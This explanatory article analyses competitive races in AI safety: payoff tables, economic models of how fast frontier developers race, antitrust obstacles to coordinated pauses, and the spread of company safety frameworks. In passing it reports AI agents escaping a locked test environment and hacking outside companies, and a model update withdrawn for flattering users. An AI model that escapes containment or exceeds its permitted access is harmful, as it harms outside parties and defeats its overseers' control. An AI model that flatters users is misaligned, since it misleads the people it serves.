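# Races to the top in AI safety regulation, and whether they work between countries

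## What is a race to the top in AI safety?

A race to the top in AI safety is competition that raises safety standards. Companies or governments take more care because others have done so, and because they gain by matching or exceeding them. In a race to the bottom, competition lowers safety standards because precautions take time or money that rivals do not spend. Both terms predate the debate about AI safety. American lawyers argued over them for decades in disputes about company law and pollution.

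The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. For them, taking care means testing a model for dangerous behaviour during development, securing it against misuse, delaying its release until the test results are in, and sometimes abandoning a project.

### What care costs, and who bears the harm

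In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what companies give up to develop AI responsibly. Testing and safety research take staff and money. Some safeguards make the product worse, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, and some lucrative products never reach the market because the company judges them too harmful. Above all, responsible development takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to build a system can lock in customers, patent its methods, or buy up scarce chips and talent. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be an advantage in AI, since latecomers can often save money by learning from the front-runner. If the advantage is weak, developers have less reason to hurry, which weakens the case for expecting a race to the bottom.

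Safety research also takes computing power away from other uses, because a developer needs the same chips to serve customers and train stronger models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model on this constraint. The baseline assumes that a developer at full speed puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety.

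Developers sometimes delay their own work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had to pause its own model training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

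In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make carelessness expensive. Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues think they probably do not race to the bottom on safety because these pressures already make them bear much of the cost of their failures. The pressures on AI developers are weaker. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. An unsafe model may also harm people who never bought it, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver.

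Gan calls one part of this problem the hazard externality, meaning the catastrophe risk that a developer's speed imposes on others. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company ruins all of them. With three companies, each counts only about a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals. The companies in the model also ignore the public's losses.

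### The older debate

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. States earn revenue from incorporations, so they have a reason to offer laws that attract companies. In a 1933 dissent, the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described the result as a race of laxity. The law professor William Cary made the same criticism in 1974, chiefly of Delaware, the state most successful at attracting incorporations. Three years later, Ralph Winter argued the opposite, that competition pushes states towards laws that serve investors.

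The disagreement is about whose wishes the states are trying to meet. As *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) explains, one camp expects competition to produce the laws that are best for shareholders. The other expects laws that protect managers, because managers choose where to incorporate. A later work, *Corporate Charter Competition*, rejects both views and argues that the competition can produce only deregulation.

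In a parallel dispute over pollution, supporters of federal environmental standards argued that states would otherwise weaken their rules to attract industry. Richard Revesz argues in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that this reasoning is flawed as a general case for federal minimum standards, but he accepts that there is a sound case for federal intervention where pollution crosses state lines and the states cannot strike a bargain about it. Similarly, someone who doubts that competition erodes AI safety standards can still favour a shared rule, on the ground that the harm from one developer's carelessness falls on people outside the company and the country.

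Competition between jurisdictions can also run upwards. Political scientists speak of a "California effect" when other states' rules move towards California's stricter ones.

### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or careless. The table lists their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
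| **A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. A therefore gains 1 by being careless whatever B does, which makes carelessness what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose carelessness and get 2 each, although both would have had 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would gain by cutting corners even if A were certain that B would be careful.

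Now let a government charge each careless developer a penalty of 2.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is careless** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 0 by being careless. Each developer now does better by being careful whatever the other does, so both are careful and neither is penalized. Each gets 3, up from 2 before the government stepped in. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

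Carelessness gained a developer 1 extra, so a penalty changes the outcome only if it is above 1. A smaller penalty costs developers money without making them more careful. If inspectors catch only half of all carelessness, the penalty has to exceed 2 to have the same effect. Detecting carelessness is a serious difficulty in practice because, as Askell and colleagues stress, the safety of an AI system is hard to measure, even for the people who built it.

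Whom the rule covers matters as much. Suppose the government can charge A but not B, because B is in another country. A still does best by being careful, and B still does best by being careless. The payoffs are 1 for A and 4 for B, so A is worse off than it was with no rule.

The tables leave out the public. A price war is also a dilemma between companies, as Askell and colleagues note, but customers benefit from it. A race to the bottom on safety harms outsiders as well as the companies, so the total harm from the careless outcome is larger than the drop from 3 to 2.

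### When care depends on the other side's care

We can change one number in the first table so that a careless developer facing a careful one gets 2 instead of 4. The payoff might be lower because customers shun the careless developer, or because the system it rushes out is so dangerous that winning is worth little.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
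| **A is careless** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice, getting 3 rather than 2 if both are careful and 2 rather than 1 if both are careless. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, with both developers careful or both careless, and which one they reach depends on what each believes about the other. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A can then expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from being careful and always gets 2 from being careless, so A should be careful when *p* is above one half.

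In a stag hunt, credible evidence of good intentions can be enough for cooperation. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the stag hunt the easier problem. Every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

Competition between two frontier AI companies could shift from something like a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as their models grow more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology, under the threat of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm carries on whatever its rival does, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt.

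Company leaders' public statements do not settle whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He thought he would, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well. These answers fit a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint care to joint carelessness. Axios calls the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows alone risks defeat, but the lone careful developer gets 1 in both games. The games differ in what a company would do once it was sure that its rivals had stopped, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

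Developers may also not want joint care at all. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn 1 each. Over a whole race, the careful pair can expect 59 each. The careless pair can expect 68 each if the risk they have built up does not wipe out their earnings, so joint care is better for the players only if the chance of ruin exceeds about 13 percent. Developers who put the danger lower than that would see nothing to gain from a shared rule, even if the people exposed to the harm wanted one.

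Economists call care a strategic complement if one developer's care makes others more careful, and a strategic substitute if it makes them less careful. In the stag hunt above, A loses 1 by being careful when B is careless and gains 1 when B is careful, so care is a complement. In the prisoner's dilemma, A loses 1 either way, so B's care doesn't affect A's choice. Care can be a substitute when one developer can rely on another's efforts. For example, if A's caution makes a shared catastrophe less likely, B may decide to go a little faster. Askell and colleagues point out that in games of this kind, trusting a rival more gives a developer less reason to cooperate.

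### Two levers and three outcomes

The penalty in the example is a simple common rule, a binding requirement that applies equally to every developer in a jurisdiction. It changes the payoffs, so it can work even if care is not a complement, meaning that one developer's care does not give the others more reason to take care. The other approach is voluntary leadership, in which a company at or near the front takes more care than it has to and tries to get its rivals to follow. Its success depends on how they respond. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way, and their responses do not necessarily reinforce its restraint. A leader can try to improve its chances by making care an advantage, for instance by winning recruits and customers who value it. This is what Anthropic means by a "Race to the Top", although Amodei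 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Voluntary leadership and regulation can work together. The forum post *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that voluntary leadership must be accompanied by regulation, which it calls "lifting up the floor". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

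That proposal could succeed in three ways, which people often conflate under the name "race to the top". Another developer might admit evaluators because Anthropic had done so. The United States might require developers to admit them. Or China might adopt a similar requirement after seeing the American one. A company that has copied a practice can drop it once it becomes expensive, which is much harder if the law requires it. But a law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, and a foreign government has its own reasons for adopting a similar law or refusing to.

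Changes in foreign companies' conduct are especially easy to confuse with changes in foreign governments' rules. According to *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, a company can respond to a country's strict rule by complying, moving the regulated activity somewhere laxer while still serving customers in that country, or leaving the market. A foreign company that complies to keep its customers has changed its conduct, but its own government may have changed nothing. The phrase "Brussels effect", for the spread of European Union rules abroad, covers both compliance by foreign companies and the adoption of similar rules by foreign governments. A foreign government may even loosen its rules in response. *AI regulation* gives the example of Ireland, which long presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the Union and had more reason to loosen its rules further as more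 technology companies settled there.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate, shared pace of AI development. Within one country, a legislature can impose the penalty of 2 on both developers. If one developer is American and the other Chinese, no authority can do so unless the two governments agree to it.

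## What changes when a rule binds every developer in a country?

The tables above use invented payoffs. Economists have built models that derive such payoffs from the danger of the technology and the reward for being first. These models give some idea of how much a common rule could slow developers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and *e* is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to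 1 (as much as a disaster). With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that finds itself only just ahead drops its precautions to stay there.

### A race between three developers

Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety research takes a fixed 5 percent of each developer's computing power, so each developer decides only how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Putting more into capability research gets a developer through takeoff sooner.

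The danger is a loss of control over AI. Gan measures it as a hazard, or monthly rate. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The hazard rises with the capability of the models in use, and training a stronger model adds to it because nobody yet knows how that model will behave. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model.

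Delay therefore means that people know more about safety when each new model arrives, but also that they live with each dangerous model for longer. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which total hazard falls if all the developers take one month longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, *V* would be negative, and developers would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule. So the case for a speed limit depends on researchers making good use of the extra time.

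### The hurdle for slowing down

Suppose *N* developers are moving at the same pace, and one considers delaying by a month. Its models create 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so its delay would cut total hazard by *V*/*N*.

The delay makes the developer's profits worth less today because they arrive later. Gan uses a discount rate, *r*, of 0.25 percent a month. The delay also makes the developer less likely to win a commercial prize, Π, which goes to one company and represents market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early arrival matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which gives a developer one year ahead of two rivals, themselves tied, a 55 percent chance of the prize.

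When the developers are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers one developer's chance by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize, Π, gives the developer's expected loss. The developer's expected value is Π/*N* + *B*, where *B* is the value the company has whether or not it wins. As a share of that expected value, the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. Gan assumes that π is one half.

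The developer accepts the delay only if the benefit to it exceeds both costs:

*V*/*N* > *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the level that *V* has to exceed, which Gan calls the racing hurdle:

*V* > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three developers, *Nr* is 0.75 percent, and κ(*N* − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The hurdle is therefore about 8.3 percent a month.

A common rule that delays every developer by a month reduces the hazard by the full *V* and doesn't change any developer's chance of winning the prize. The only loss is *r*, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

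Suppose the hazard would fall by 3 percent if every developer waited another month. Developers under a common rule would accept the delay, because the 3 percent reduction outweighs the 0.25 percent they would lose to discounting. A developer that waited alone would cut the hazard by only 1 percent and lose 2.75 percent (0.25 to discounting and 2.5 in lost chances of the prize), so it would not wait.

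Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary discounting, which a common rule doesn't remove. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

### What the common rule achieves

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
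| One slows to the common pace, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 months | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the pace that would maximize the developers' joint profit, which is close to a halt. They still reach the end because Gan assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months, however slowly the developer goes. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of a developer's computing power is more than all it had at the start. A real company that had almost stopped improving its models might struggle to pay for that growth. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine as a law, but it lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

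When one developer adopts the common pace alone, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. The other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent. Because the careful developer is now unlikely to win, each rival's chance of the prize rises from one in three to almost one in two, so each gains slightly less by going faster. By Gan's formulas, the careful developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Milder restraint would hurt its chances less but would also prevent less of the risk. If one developer cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

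Gan finds that rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of each company's value. In the terms of the previous section, one developer's care would then be a substitute for the others'.

A promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold either. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 percent, below the 8.3 percent needed to make waiting worthwhile, so each developer would gain by speeding up again. A common rule therefore needs enforcement for as long as the race lasts.

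Gan also compares the two forces that drive the race. If arriving early brought no advantage, the risk would be 12 percent, close to what the common rule achieves. If developers still competed for the prize but each had to count all the harm from its own speed, roughly as under a perfect liability law, the risk would be 33 percent. The two forces multiply each other, so a developer that ignores two thirds of the harm needs only a third of the private gain to justify the same speed. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule therefore depends on the order of removal. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first, and 39 percent if developers already count all the harm.

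### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. These figures are judgements, which Gan uses to describe a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that figure. The 7.5 percent is therefore what the prize would have to contribute to explain the assumed speed. Nobody has measured how strongly real developers respond to a head start.

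If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent. But the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle rather than 33 times. The share of the race explained by the contest, averaged over the two orders of removal, drops from 65 to 44 percent, and the hazard externality accounts for the larger part.

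If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain why developers go so fast, even without the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, which is below that threshold, but argues that these estimates also cover slower and more careful futures, so the risk at full speed should be higher.

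The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then more dangerous, so developers reduce their exposure more by rushing. If κ stays at 0.075, developers facing a one-year takeoff put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research.

### Spending floors and publication

A government could require developers to use more of their computing power for safety research instead of limiting their speed. In Gan's model, developers undo part of the benefit by going faster, because safety research makes speed less dangerous and they still want the prize. If every developer has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, racing developers raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Combining the same safety requirement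 with the common pace lowers it to 4 percent.

If audits make safety research more productive, developers also offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by speeding up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for audits and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but does not slow the race. These measures are still worth having, because a fall in risk from 75 to 54 percent is larger than the fall a single developer achieves by almost stopping.

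Full publication works differently. If every developer immediately published all its findings on capabilities, nobody could get ahead, because each discovery would move all the developers forward together. The contest would disappear. So would the hazard externality, because a developer's research would raise the danger of the one frontier they all share, and that developer would bear the danger in full. Developers would then choose the common pace voluntarily.

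In practice, publication falls well short of this. A delay of a few months gives the advantage back to whoever made the discovery, and companies can keep their best work private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model. Requiring a developer to report how much it spends on safety gives rivals no findings to use.

### When developers would slow down without a rule

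In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can match a rival's slowdown or punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

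A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the threshold. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) compared with both racing. If the leader paces while its trailing rival races, the leader gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, and is safe only until the rival catches up. Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with these two amounts.

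With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, it is too small to justify giving up growth, so the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, the leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does, so pacing is stable but permanent racing no longer is.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. The leader starts at the threshold and considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on and better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it could have had by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects the rival not to respond.

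In the middle range, a common rule would help the firms reach an outcome that both prefer. Once they were pacing, neither would want to break away as long as it expected the other to notice and respond, so enforcement could be fairly light. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, but none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none was confident that the others would follow. That fits the middle range, although developers who thought the risk was low would have behaved the same way.

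When risk is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both slow down, so they would oppose a rule that slowed them and break it if they could. When risk is high, the firms may slow down without a rule, provided that safety has not fallen too far behind. If it has, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

This is much more hopeful than Gan's result, in which developers race at a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The results differ largely because in Gan's model every developer's systems add to the danger, so one that slows down cannot make the others safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system matters, so a leader that stops limits the danger for both firms until its rival catches up. Gan's assumption seems more realistic when several companies have systems of similar strength, as they do now. Fudenberg and Koh's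 would fit better if one company were far ahead.

### Hidden progress

AI developers can use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks away then builds a lead before its rival notices, and keeps it even if the rival responds by racing. A longer delay makes breaking away more tempting.

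When the risk is low, pacing is impossible, however soon firms see each other's internal progress. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay in seeing that progress is short, and at high enough risk they can sustain it whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by making internal progress visible sooner. Firms could still race, because seeing a rival's progress doesn't by itself make a firm expect the rival to hold back.

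Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from doing so. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) found that Armstrong and colleagues' result holds only when a tiny lead decides who wins. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race safer, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less.

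### The number of developers

In Gan's model, each developer faces a higher hurdle when it has more competitors. Two developers would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the AI they build is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects building the technology to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it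 may as well try to win.

That critical number also determines whether limiting computing power improves safety. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes the technology safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but when there are more, it makes the technology more dangerous. A government that rationed chips among two or three developers could therefore delay the technology but make it less safe.

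Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one company. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only slightly, and can even speed up if the prize is small. Theory cannot settle how rivals would behave.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back a product to learn from their rivals' experiments. They expect premature release to be more likely when the firms use similar technology.

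### Which rules change the incentive to race

In Gan's model, a speed limit on every developer is the only one of these rules that slows the race without requiring companies to give away their discoveries. It is also the hardest to enforce. A developer that secretly broke the limit would still improve its chance of winning the prize, so inspectors would have to see how it uses its computing power, including on unreleased models.

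The effect of an audit depends on what the auditor reports and to whom. Checking that a company follows its own safety procedures may make its models safer, but it doesn't reduce what the company gains by going faster. If the auditor also tells rivals or a regulator how capable the company's unreleased models are, the company can no longer build a lead in secret. That helps if developers already think the danger is serious, but if they think it is slight, they will race even when they can see one another's progress, and only a binding limit will stop them.

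### Agreeing on a pace without a law

Developers might try to set a common pace themselves rather than wait for a legislature, but in the United States that could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds regardless of the reason, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

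The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends largely on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until the problem was solved. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor carry more risk, and a formal pact carries the most. A pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties if anyone is to trust it, but these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

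A safety defence against an antitrust claim might fail. An association of American engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

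On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence consists of the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), so even replying in public to a rival's proposal now carries some legal risk.

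Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

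The suspicion has some basis, because the common pace in Gan's model maximizes the developers' joint profit, which is also what a cartel does. Customers would have more computing power for a time but would wait years longer for better models. Gan's model contains no prices, so we cannot tell from it whether customers would gain or lose overall. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, but he distinguishes an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or sales.

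Existing law may allow some cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began seeking comment on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The two agencies could use the guidance to explain which kinds of joint pause they would judge on their merits, but customers and state governments could still sue.

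Felstead argues that a statute would largely solve the problem, because companies that stop work when the law requires it are not conspiring. The subscribers suing the four companies do not object to the companies asking Congress for such a law, or to any one company deciding by itself to slow down.

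## Can a leading company pull its rivals towards safer practice?

American antitrust law allows each company to be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic has built its strategy on the expectation that its rivals will follow its lead, so its record since 2023 is the best available test of voluntary leadership.

### Amodei's theory

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from November 2026, Amodei describes how one careful company could change the others. The company can publish its safety methods for them to adopt. Its practices can attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. It can also publish detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

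Most of Amodei's evidence concerns recruitment. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

Amodei doesn't name the companies or the practices, so outsiders cannot check his claim. It is plausible, since frontier developers compete for the same scarce researchers. But job candidates can reward only what they can see from outside, such as a published safety policy. They can hardly find out whether a company stops a training run when a test goes badly.

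Publishing safety methods makes it easier for rivals to take care. In the first two-developer example above, a developer gained 1 by being careless whatever the other did. A free method that reduced the burden of care by more than 1 would make care the better choice for both, even without penalties or trust. But published methods can't remove the time a company spends waiting for its test results, and in a race that delay may be the largest burden.

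Customers reward safety when they notice that it is missing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them. But users are much less able to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

Some customers also want fewer restrictions. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Consumers seem to have rewarded the refusal, as Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. But the government had another supplier within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's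 concerns, though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company influences its rivals more than one further back, but its lead also speeds up the field. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this. He still thinks its record supports the strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

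### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic often cites safety frameworks as an example of a race to the top. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

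| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17, 23 |

The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were pushing the companies in the same direction. In autumn 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. OpenAI announced it was working on its framework a few days before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

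At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit opened. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month. Competition for recruits and customers would not explain why so many companies published so close to the deadline.

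Companies also had reason to expect laws. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required large developers to write safety policies, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act also came into force that August. A company that expects a requirement gives up little by adopting the practice early, and may hope to influence the law.

Anthropic's influence is easier to see in what the frameworks contain. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The Seoul commitments had a similar design. Companies promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this approach, since METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had promoted policies of this kind since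 2023. But governments can more easily ask for something that a leading company already does. Companies probably took the template from Anthropic and METR, and the summits gave them a deadline for adopting it.

### From paper to practice

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks that companies have published. They typically set capability thresholds, describe how the company will protect its models from theft and misuse, and name conditions for halting deployment or development. Two companies can include all of these elements and still differ greatly in how dangerous a model must be before they act.

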